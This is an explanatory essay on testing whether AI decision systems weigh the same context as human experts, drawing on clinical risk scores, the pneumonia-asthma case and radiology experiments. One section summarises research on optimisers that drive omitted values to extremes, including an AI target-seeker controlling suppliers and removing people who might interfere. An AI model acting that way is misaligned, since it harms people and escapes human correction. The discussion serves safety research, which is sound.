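# Testing whether an AI system takes in the full context a human uses when making a decision

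## What has to be shown, and why it matters for alignment

Professionals such as doctors and judges draw on more than the facts on a form when they make decisions. AI systems now make or recommend many of the same decisions, and good results alone do not show whether they consider the same things. Testing this means finding out which facts and considerations people use to decide, then checking whether the AI receives them, whether they change its decision, and by how much. This work is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Many of its methods come from statistics and the psychology of judgement.

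*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a patient who arrives in an emergency department bleeding from the stomach or gut. The doctor has to admit her or send her home, and can use a standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Its nine inputs are two blood tests (urea nitrogen and haemoglobin), blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or a recent faint. Totals run from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Suppose this patient scores 1, but the doctor learns in conversation that she takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, and decides to admit her. The score has no field for blood thinners, and her electronic record may not mention them either, for instance if she has rarely seen a doctor before.

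### Context, cues and decisions

The decision in this case is whether to admit or discharge the patient. Its context is all the facts and values, in the case and its setting, that bear on that choice. A cue is one separable piece of context, such as the patient's use of blood thinners.

Other fields use "context" differently. In human-computer interaction, it commonly means any information that characterises a situation. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reserves "context" for the meaning a person gives to a situation and calls the part an observer could record the "scene". The same living room, for example, can be one's own home or a friend's. For testing decisions, the important distinction is between what bears on the choice and what does not. If the patient dreads this hospital because her husband died in it, that meaning is a cue like any other, provided it ought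 to affect what the doctor does.

Some context is factual and some concerns value. Factual context helps predict what will happen, such as that blood thinners raise the chance of a severe bleed. Value context determines which outcomes are worth having and what sacrifices they justify. Suppose the patient is 84 and says she would accept some extra risk to sleep in her own bed. Her statement is a fact, but how much her wish should count against a small chance of death is a question of value. The distinction matters because missing facts and missing values need different fixes. An AI could predict her risk of bleeding perfectly and still decide badly because it gives her wish no importance, and more medical data would not correct that.

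### The claim in four parts

The statement that an AI takes in the context a human uses breaks down into four claims about each cue:

- Access: the cue is present in what the AI receives or can look up.
- Identification: the AI can state the cue correctly when someone asks about it.
- Influence: changing the cue, with all else held fixed, changes the AI's decision.
- Weight: the cue moves the AI's decisions to a suitable degree, relative to the other cues.

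Each can hold even when the next one does not. We can see this by replacing the risk score with a language model that reads the patient's whole record and recommends admission or discharge.

If nobody recorded that the patient takes blood thinners, access fails. The fact is then private information, which means that the human uses it but the AI's input doesn't contain it. An AI that can question the patient could learn the fact, but only if it asks.

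Now suppose page forty of the record does list the drug, under a brand name, so access holds. If the model answers no when asked whether the patient takes a blood thinner, identification fails.

A better model answers yes and names the drug, but it recommends discharge whether or not the drug is on the list. The drug had no influence on the recommendation. This failure is easy to miss because a correct answer about the drug looks like evidence that the model used it. Testers can catch it with a matched pair, which is two versions of a case that differ only in one cue.

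Finally, suppose the drug does change the recommendation, but in only 2 of every 100 otherwise similar cases, while it would change the doctor's decision in 30. The cue has some influence but too little weight. A cue can also have too much weight, or shift the recommendation in the wrong direction, as happened in the pneumonia model described below.

A system can sometimes have one of the four parts without the one before it. A cue can influence a system that cannot state it, much as a doctor may act on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. A system can also respond to a stand-in for the cue. If older patients take blood thinners more often, a model given only age will treat many of them cautiously, and on average it may seem to be using information about the drugs. But it will make the wrong decision for young patients who take them and older patients who don't.

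Testers can judge whether an AI gives a cue "suitable" weight against either the weight that human decision-makers actually give it or the weight that the outcomes would justify. They can estimate the human weight with a lens model, which describes a judge by the weights that best reproduce their decisions from a list of cues. The two standards should be close where the humans are good at the task and will differ where the humans are biased, so testers have to choose one before looking at the results. By then they also have to set the tolerance, which is the largest difference between human and AI use of context that they will accept, and the case population, which is the range of cases from which the test cases come and to which a result applies. For example, testing whether a model weighs blood thinners properly in adults with bleeding doesn't show whether it does so in children or in patients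 with stroke.

### Same context, same decision, same reasoning

Agreement between an AI and a human is weak evidence that they used the same context. The doctor may admit a patient because she takes blood thinners, while the score leads to the same decision because her haemoglobin is low. They will then disagree about a patient who takes blood thinners but has normal blood tests. Two doctors can also know the same facts, give them the same relative importance and still decide differently, because one accepts a little more risk when sending people home.

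Using the same context is also a weaker requirement than reasoning in the same way. An experienced doctor may recognise a dangerous patient at a glance while a program adds up points, and both may give proper weight to the patient's use of blood thinners. Whether an AI's stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the decision, is a separate question, because a system can use every relevant cue and still misdescribe how it reached its decision.

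An AI can satisfy the four-part claim and still use more information than humans do. A system that outperforms doctors will probably rely on some patterns that no doctor has noticed. But the AI must also use the information that people rely on for good reason. Any extra cues need their own scrutiny, since some of them turn out to be coincidences in the data.

### Right on familiar cases for the wrong reason

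In an Aventine interview, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes image recognisers that performed just as well when shown only a few pixels around the edge of each picture, with none of the object. They had learned which backgrounds happened to appear with certain objects in the training pictures. Russell names no particular study, so this is more an illustration than a result, but the mechanism is clear enough. As long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, the backgrounds still predict the objects and accuracy stays high, but the recognisers could fail on a traffic light against an unusual sky.

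A medical example is much better documented. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project of the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. Another team member used a less accurate method that produced rules people could read, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

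Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of the others. The data recorded which patients had asthma and which survived, but the models could not separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the extra care. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent home the patients whom intensive care had been keeping alive.

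In terms of the four parts, the models had access to the asthma cue, and it influenced their output. But its weight had the wrong sign for the decision because the models lacked another piece of context, the intensive care that followed. Ordinary accuracy testing would not have exposed this, since patients in the test set had received the same care.

The project chose logistic regression for use on real patients. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The team could also have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but it worried about other problems in them that it could not see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe.

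Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and they suspected the same cause. The data recorded blood urea nitrogen as zero when staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model gave those patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well, so the zeros reflected the doctors' impressions of their patients.

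Whether such a model is wrong depends on the decision it is used for. Caruana (2022) describes it in the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* as a good model for health insurers that needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get, and asthmatics do fare better with it. The hospital has to know how they would fare without that care. So a test has to specify the decision before anyone can judge how much weight a cue should get.

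### What an optimiser does with whatever its objective omits

The other reason for concern is more about values than facts, and it applies to systems that push hard towards a goal. Most of the theory treats such a system as an optimiser, which searches for the action that scores highest on a given objective. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, Russell (2014) argues that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them (k < n), "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. The system may sacrifice that variable for a small gain in something the objective counts, even if the objective doesn't directly reward the harm.

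The word "often" carries some weight. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether the claim holds when the target is modest. An AI told to make as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world's widget industry. An AI told to make 15, where conventional methods make 10 and efficient ones make 15, seems to have no such reason. But suppose its score is $-(v-15)^2$, where $v$ is the number of widgets. The expected score is then

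$$-\mathrm{Var}(v) - (\mathrm{E}[v]-15)^2.$$

Efficient manufacturing satisfies the second term. The first term rewards making the output ever more certain, which in an unpredictable world could mean building excess capacity, controlling suppliers and removing people who might interfere. Modest targets therefore help less than one might hope, at least for a system capable enough to act on that incentive.

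Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned Russell's argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. More of any attribute is always better for the human. Limited resources make it impossible to have a lot of every attribute at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot increases its own objective as much as possible.

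If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

In the paper's example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care about four attributes but put two of them in the objective. A simplified version with only two goods shows the same pattern. Let $a$ be advertising revenue and $w$ community well-being. The human values the sum $a + w$, the constraint is $a^2 + w^2 \le 100$, and neither good can fall below zero. The robot's objective includes only revenue.

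| Revenue (in the objective) | Well-being (omitted) | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first, pursuing the incomplete objective benefits the human. Anyone who checked the system only up to a revenue of 7 would conclude that leaving out well-being did no harm. Beyond that point, the loss in well-being outweighs each gain in revenue, and the robot leaves the human worse off than at the start.

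The loss in this example is limited to 10 because well-being cannot fall below zero. The main theorem concerns what happens when that minimum is lower. If the constraint is changed to $e^a + e^w \le 100$ and well-being can be negative, revenue can reach 4.595 with well-being at 0, for a total of about 4.6. With well-being at −100, revenue can reach 4.605, but the total is about −95. The robot gives up a hundred units of well-being for a hundredth of a unit of revenue because its objective includes only revenue.

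Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that omitting attributes can lead to losses of any size under two conditions. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states above any given level of value form a compact set). The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In practice, the second condition is the one to check, because leaving out something that can hardly get worse does little harm.

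The meta-review from NeurIPS 2020, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, lists the applicability of the results to current settings among the reviewers' concerns. The concern is fair, because a language model that advises on hospital admissions does not increase one quantity indefinitely. The theorem gives a reason to expect omissions to do more harm as optimisation gets stronger, but not an estimate of how much harm they do today.

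Newer theory supports this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise a fixed objective which scores only outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Incompetent agents are safe in this model, as when a robot with an untrained controller falls over and stays down. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces something of value. The catastrophe result does not cover training a system to imitate human actions, because such training scores the actions themselves. For testing, this implies that good results at one level of capability may not carry over to a stronger system with the same objective.

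An objective still doesn't have to list everything anyone cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the human gains if the robot leaves the omitted attributes as it found them. The human can also gain by revising the objective as things change, provided the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. At each stage, the objective should contain the attributes that bring the most value per unit of resources. In the table, that is revenue at the start and well-being once revenue has passed 7.07, so the right weights depend on the current state. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. Such a machine would generally avoid disturbing things whose value it does not know.

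All these remedies depend on someone noticing that a consideration is missing. Nobody can read a trained system's objective from its code, so the main way to notice is to vary the consideration and see whether the system's decisions change.

### The case for judging by outcomes alone

Many people would reject the demand that an AI consider the same context as a human. If an AI's patients live longer, they would say, it hardly matters whether the AI considered what a doctor would have considered. Past research on prediction supports this view. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding, known since the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954, that even very simple formulas often predict better than experts.

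Some of the things that influence human decisions are also not worth copying. *Auditing for Human Expertise* cites research on juvenile court judges in Louisiana who gave longer sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. An AI that responded to every cue the judges did would also give longer sentences after those losses. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among the weaknesses of the human supervision that alignment training depends on.

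This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks an AI system should give every consideration the weight that humans give it. It is weaker against the narrower demand that good reasons not be left out. A claim of "better outcomes" assumes that somebody measured the outcomes that matter, including those that are hard to count. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers leave out community well-being, the hardest of the four attributes to measure. The claim also covers only the cases and practices that somebody compared, and the pneumonia networks did better in the comparison made for them.

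A formula can also beat the experts while the experts still know something the formula lacks. Whether they do is a question of conditional independence. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if learning one tells you nothing more about the other once you know the third. Here, the doctors' decisions and what happens to patients are the two quantities, and the score's nine inputs are the third. If the decisions still help predict what happens to patients after accounting for those inputs, the doctors know something the score lacks. The evidence comes from the test for missing information, which Alur and colleagues applied to emergency-room patients with the kind of bleeding described above.

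## Finding out what information the human decision rests on

To test whether an AI uses the same context as a doctor, the tester must first find out what information the doctor uses. The tester chooses whose decisions will serve as the standard, lists the information that might influence those decisions, and measures how much each item matters by giving it to decision-makers in some cases and withholding it in others.

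### Whose decisions set the standard

The AI could be compared with one doctor, the average of a department, or a panel of specialists with plenty of time, and these standards can differ a lot. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied 9,234 first-time juvenile offenders whom 209 Louisiana judges sentenced between 1996 and 2012. For disturbing the peace, the average sentence was 313 days, with a standard deviation of 232. Some of that spread reflects real differences between cases, but the judges also had a lot of discretion and no mandatory guidelines. An AI that used context the way one judge did could do badly if it were tested against another judge.

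The football example above also comes from this study. To isolate surprise, Eren and Mocan compared the results of Louisiana State University's (LSU) games with the Las Vegas point spread, which is the bookmakers' forecast of the winning margin. They counted a defeat as an upset loss if LSU had been favoured by at least four points. In the working week after an upset loss, sentences were about 32 days longer, or 6% of the average sentence of 514 days. Upset wins had no detectable effect, and neither did other teams' games. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and the alleged offences came well before the games, so a change in the mix of cases is unlikely to explain the result. But the estimate is based on only 14 upset losses and 781 sentences. Its standard error is 13 days, so the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 6 to 58 days.

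Black defendants received most of the extra time. The effect was also larger for the judges, about a third of the total, who had earned their first degree at LSU. Averaging over many judges cancels the quirks that differ between them but keeps the ones they share, and many Louisiana judges probably follow the same team. People's decisions also vary from hour to hour. Eren and Mocan cite research in which doctors prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics as a clinic session went on.

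So the tester needs a rule for which influences count. A workable rule is to include an influence if the decision-maker, on learning of it, would be willing to give it as a reason to the person affected. This rule includes blood thinners but not football. The law rules out some other influences, such as race in a lending decision. Some are harder to classify. A doctor may send people home more readily when the ward is full, which could be seen as a bias or as a fair concern for the next patient who needs the bed.

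Value context is difficult for a different reason. Voudouris and colleagues list "plural and contested values" among the problems facing human supervision of AI. Two careful doctors may disagree about how much an 84-year-old's wish to sleep at home should count, without either being wrong. Averaging their weights would represent neither doctor's view, so the tester can instead accept a range of weights for such a cue, or state whose weighting counts, like the patients' own.

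### Drawing up the list of cues

The simplest way to list the information behind a decision is to ask the person who makes it. An emergency doctor will readily name blood pressure, haemoglobin and black stools, and probably blood thinners. But in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, a paper about how surgeons teach, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) noted that experts in various fields often omit critical information about their own judgements and decisions. Experts can easily forget to mention steps they no longer have to think about.

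Experts can also be wrong about the things they do mention. In a classic study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

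In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the rate of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

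People also reported being influenced by information that had no detectable effect. A group of 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

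Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying a theory of what usually causes such choices, and are right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. If so, a doctor who lists the information behind a decision will usually include the textbook cues that mattered, leave out the unusual ones, and add some textbook cues that had no effect.

Smith and Miller replied to the paper in 1978, arguing that its claim could not be falsified as stated and that several of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed one study and found clear evidence that its participants did have access to their mental processes. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called the paper's review of earlier research selective. They also thought its new data did not hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the hints in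 an experiment about what answer the researcher expects. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) made the philosophical point that the stocking experiment tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. This distinction may answer the experiment's challenge to introspection, but it doesn't help a tester much, because a tester wants to know the causes.

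The most useful reply for testers is Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then said how much weight they gave each attribute, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, where decision scientists had predicted about 0.44, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving such people out lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Observers who saw all of another person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, estimated that person's weights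 less accurately than the person did.

I don't think these results contradict the stocking experiment.

Morris and colleagues gave participants the nine attributes and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Participants didn't have to come up with the list themselves or notice an influence as odd as a stocking's place in a row. People may be good at rating how much each item on a list mattered to them but poor at writing the list, so it makes sense to have experts rate a list that other people have compiled, including some implausible candidates.

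Another method is to have experts think aloud while they work. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they are attending to at the time. Reports go wrong when people are asked about something they never attended to, because they have to infer the answer. Asking experts simply to think aloud should therefore disturb their work very little, while asking for information they would normally ignore can change how they think. The method misses whatever has become automatic, so the most experienced experts may report the least.

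It is also hard to tell whether people used information they don't mention. *CheXthought* (2026) is a dataset of reasoning that doctors recorded while reading chest X-rays. In 84,515 of the records, the patient's history or other clinical context was available. The doctors referred to it in 54.9% of these, with little difference between trainees and senior staff. In the rest, they may have ignored the context, or read it and found nothing worth mentioning. Readings that mentioned context were somewhat more accurate (29.4% against 24.9%), but the doctors chose when to mention it, and the gap was largest for conditions that the referral note often names or strongly implies.

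Structured interviews about past cases, a form of what psychologists call cognitive task analysis, bring out more information. The interviewer typically takes an expert back through a difficult case, builds a timeline, and asks at each decision what the expert noticed and what would have changed their mind. If asked "What would have let you send her home?", the emergency doctor might mention the blood thinners, and perhaps also that the patient lives alone. But the answers still depend on memory, and a study of memorable cases can miss cues that matter in routine ones.

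Cognitive task analysis studies are usually small. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues describe a larger one, in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through simulated emergencies and were interviewed after each. Interviewing people after each simulation leaves them less time to forget, and using simulations lets researchers choose the cases. One difficulty was getting a large, scattered team of interviewers to use the same technique.

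People other than experts also know what bears on a decision. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose consulting everyone who will choose, use, oversee or live with an AI system. The team consulting them collects their concerns, groups these into defined concepts, and links each concept to something observable. In the paper's example, a rail operator plans to screen job applicants with AI, and the question "Is the tool shifting liability to our frontline workers?" is grouped under the concept of accountability. A language model can extract the written rules from policies and logs, but finding out about informal workarounds and time pressure typically requires talking to people.

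Consultation is probably the best of these methods for finding value context, since patients know things about their own priorities that no doctor would think to list. But it collects what people believe should matter, which may differ from what affects decisions. Holmes and colleagues also illustrate their process but don't test how many of the important considerations it finds. All of these methods produce candidate considerations, and finding out which ones affect decisions takes an experiment.

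### Giving and withholding a cue

Researchers can measure a cue's effect without relying on introspection by showing the cue in a random selection of cases, hiding it in the others, and comparing the decisions. They can then see how far the cue moves decisions and whether it moves them closer to the chosen standard.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither.

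The AI, called CheXpert, gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. Its developers had trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays and no other patient information, so only the radiologists could use the patient's history. The history can matter a good deal because a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

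Radiologists differ in skill, and paying enough of them to average out those differences would be expensive. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had each radiologist work under several conditions, using three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget earlier readings.
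- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it, and saw the history for half of them.

For each patient, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought an abnormality was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The standard came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York, who read every case with its history. If their average probability was above 0.5, the abnormality counted as present. The main outcome, $Y$, is the distance between a radiologist's probability and this standard (1 for present, 0 for absent), so lower is better. The analysis fits

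$$Y = \gamma_0 + \gamma_{H}H + \gamma_{A}A + \gamma_{HA}HA + \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is 1 if the radiologist saw the history and $A$ is 1 if they saw the AI's predictions. The coefficient $\gamma_H$ is the effect of history without AI, $\gamma_A$ is the effect of AI without history, and $\gamma_{HA}$ is the amount by which having one changes the effect of the other. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the conditions don't explain.

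History reduced the distance from the standard by 4.0% of the control mean, a statistically significant gain. The average distance across the whole experiment was 0.22, so the gain was a little under 0.01 on the probability scale. An average gain this small can still include cases in which the history is decisive. If it moved the estimate 0.45 closer to the standard in 2 of every 100 readings and did nothing in the others, the average gain would be 0.009, about what the experiment found.

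The figure also covers the patient's history as a whole, so it doesn't show how much knowing about a cough helped compared with having a blood test result. None of the patients had earlier X-rays, which radiologists often rely on for comparison.

A bigger caveat is that the study measured accuracy as agreement with five other radiologists, who had also read the history. If the history misled all five in the same way, showing it to participants could bring them closer to this standard and further from the truth. The results held up under several other definitions of the standard, including one that kept only clear-cut cases, but those also rest on radiologists' opinions. Agarwal and colleagues had little choice, because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Agreement with experts is a reasonable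 measure for finding out what context experts use, but it is much weaker evidence that the context helps patients.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. It did move their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, which helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but hurt when the AI was unsure.

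To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two opinions. In simplified form,

$$\text{log-odds after seeing the AI} = b\,a + d\,h,$$

where $h$ is the log-odds the radiologist would have given alone and $a$ is the strength of the AI's evidence. An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that the radiologist doesn't already have. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight ($b < d$) and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

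Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of an abnormality at 1 to 1. The AI's prediction alone would multiply the odds by 4, but most of that comes from the same shadow, and the new information would multiply them by only 1.5. The correct probability is then 60%. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion would arrive at 80%. If they also underweight the AI's prediction, with $b = 0.5$, they would reach 67%. The two mistakes partly cancel in this case, though they won't in general.

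### Recording the human baseline without AI

Once someone has seen an AI's advice, their decisions are therefore a poor guide to what they would have decided without it. The advice may also change how they use the rest of the context. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without AI, the history improved agreement with a fully informed benchmark most in the cases where it was most informative. When the AI's predictions appeared alongside the history, the pattern reversed, and radiologists moved further from the benchmark in those cases.

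If an AI makes the evidence from the image more precise, it is rational for the history to count for relatively less. In an invented example, the image has a precision of 3 and the history has a precision of 1, so the history gets a weight of 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. If the AI raises the precision of the image evidence to 4, the weight of the history should fall to 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. In the experiment, the value that radiologists drew from the history fell by about 2.6 times as much as this kind of reweighting would justify. In the invented example, a fall 2.6 times as large would be 13 percentage points instead of 5, leaving the history with a weight of 12%.

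The radiologists remained active but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. The loss appeared in all but the most skilled groups.

Agarwal and colleagues found no interaction between AI and history on average across all cases. This does not contradict the INSEAD result, which is about which cases benefit from the history. If AI advice reduces the value of history where it matters most and raises it slightly elsewhere, the average interaction can be close to zero.

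Researchers should therefore record the human baseline before the decision-makers see any AI output. Otherwise they may compare the AI with people who have already dropped part of the context because of AI advice, and the AI will seem to match human judgement better than it does. A two-week break may be enough to clear the effect of a particular prediction. In the Vietnamese sessions, radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it in an earlier session. Longer-term habits are harder to remove, and about 60% of the 227 radiologists had worked with AI tools before the experiment.

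### Whether the list can ever be complete

Experiments can only test cues that somebody thought of. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, gives a reason to expect that some will be missed: "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi's earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart and ribs and suspects the experts of making up the rest. After some weeks of looking at X-rays and listening to the experts, the student begins to see the details, without having been given rules for finding them.

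Tacit knowledge may still be testable. Nisbett and Wilson measured the effect of position even though the shoppers couldn't report it. A tester can vary information that an expert uses but can't put into words, provided the tester thinks of it.

Work on the frame problem raises a deeper doubt. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the problem in 1969, while trying to represent actions in logic. To prove that someone could look up a telephone number and then make the call, they had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A program with 20 actions and 100 facts might need 2,000 such statements, one for each pair of action and fact, nearly all of them needed only to state that nothing changed. Logicians later found compact ways to express what an action leaves unchanged.

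Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a reasoner knows what is relevant without first checking everything. Daniel Dennett's essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates it with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers then build a robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and is still setting aside thousands of irrelevant ones when its bomb explodes.

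Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that when people decide what to believe, anything they know may bear on anything else. For example, if a bridge on a patient's only route back to the hospital is closed, that matters to a doctor deciding whether to send the patient home with stomach bleeding. No doctor would list bridges as a cue for this decision, yet most would immediately see why the closure mattered if the patient mentioned it.

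Hubert Dreyfus went further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people rely on a background of bodily skills and shared practices to judge what is relevant, and that no collection of facts can replace this background because each fact needs more background to determine when it matters. For example, living alone is a reason to admit the patient, but a weaker one if her neighbour is a nurse who will be at home tonight.

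One reply to these arguments is that they were about programs whose designers wrote the knowledge in by hand. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, without being given a list of what is relevant, and they can usually identify the problem with the bomb on the wagon or the closed bridge. This is a good reply to the claim that a machine needs a complete list before it can respond sensibly to context.

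A model's learned sense of relevance may not match the human one in a particular kind of decision. The pneumonia models, for example, learned which factors were relevant and treated asthma as protective. Text may also leave out background that everyone on a ward knows but nobody writes down. Testing whether a model has picked up a piece of context requires varying that piece, so the tester needs a list of the relevant context even if the model can learn without one.

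Testers can at least estimate how incomplete their list is. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations so far and $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If interviews with doctors have produced 300 mentions of cues, and 12 cues came up only once, the chance that the next mention will be of a new cue is about 12/300, or 4%. This assumes that later interviews resemble the earlier ones, and it covers only cues that people can report. Interviewing more shoppers would probably never have put the position of the stockings on the list.

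## Testing whether the human uses information the AI never receives

A tester can detect that a human is using private information without knowing what the information is. For example, a doctor might see two patients whose inputs to the AI are identical. She admits one and sends the other home, and only the patient she admitted turns out to have needed the hospital. One such case could be luck, but if it keeps happening, doctors must be using something that the AI doesn't receive. Alur and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea for their study of patients with bleeding from the stomach or gut.

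### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

An alternative is to check whether the doctors or the AI predict better. Experts usually lose these comparisons. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the record back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would reoffend after parole. Burgess scored each man by counting how many of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, applied to him. Of the 68 men who scored at least 16, only one committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 who scored below five did. Two prison psychiatrists who assessed the same population did no better than this score.

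Paul Meehl's 1954 book collected a dozen more studies with similar results, and later reviews reached the same conclusion. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average in studies of human health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, although one might have expected interviews to help them.

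Recht argues that the rules of these comparisons favour the formula "almost by definition". Meehl assumed that the expert and the formula had the same data, and scored both on their average success. Say 100 patients have identical data and 30 of them will need the hospital. If all mistakes count equally, the best rule is to send all 100 home and be right 70 times. An expert with the same data can't tell which 30 they are, so she can match the rule but can beat it only by luck.

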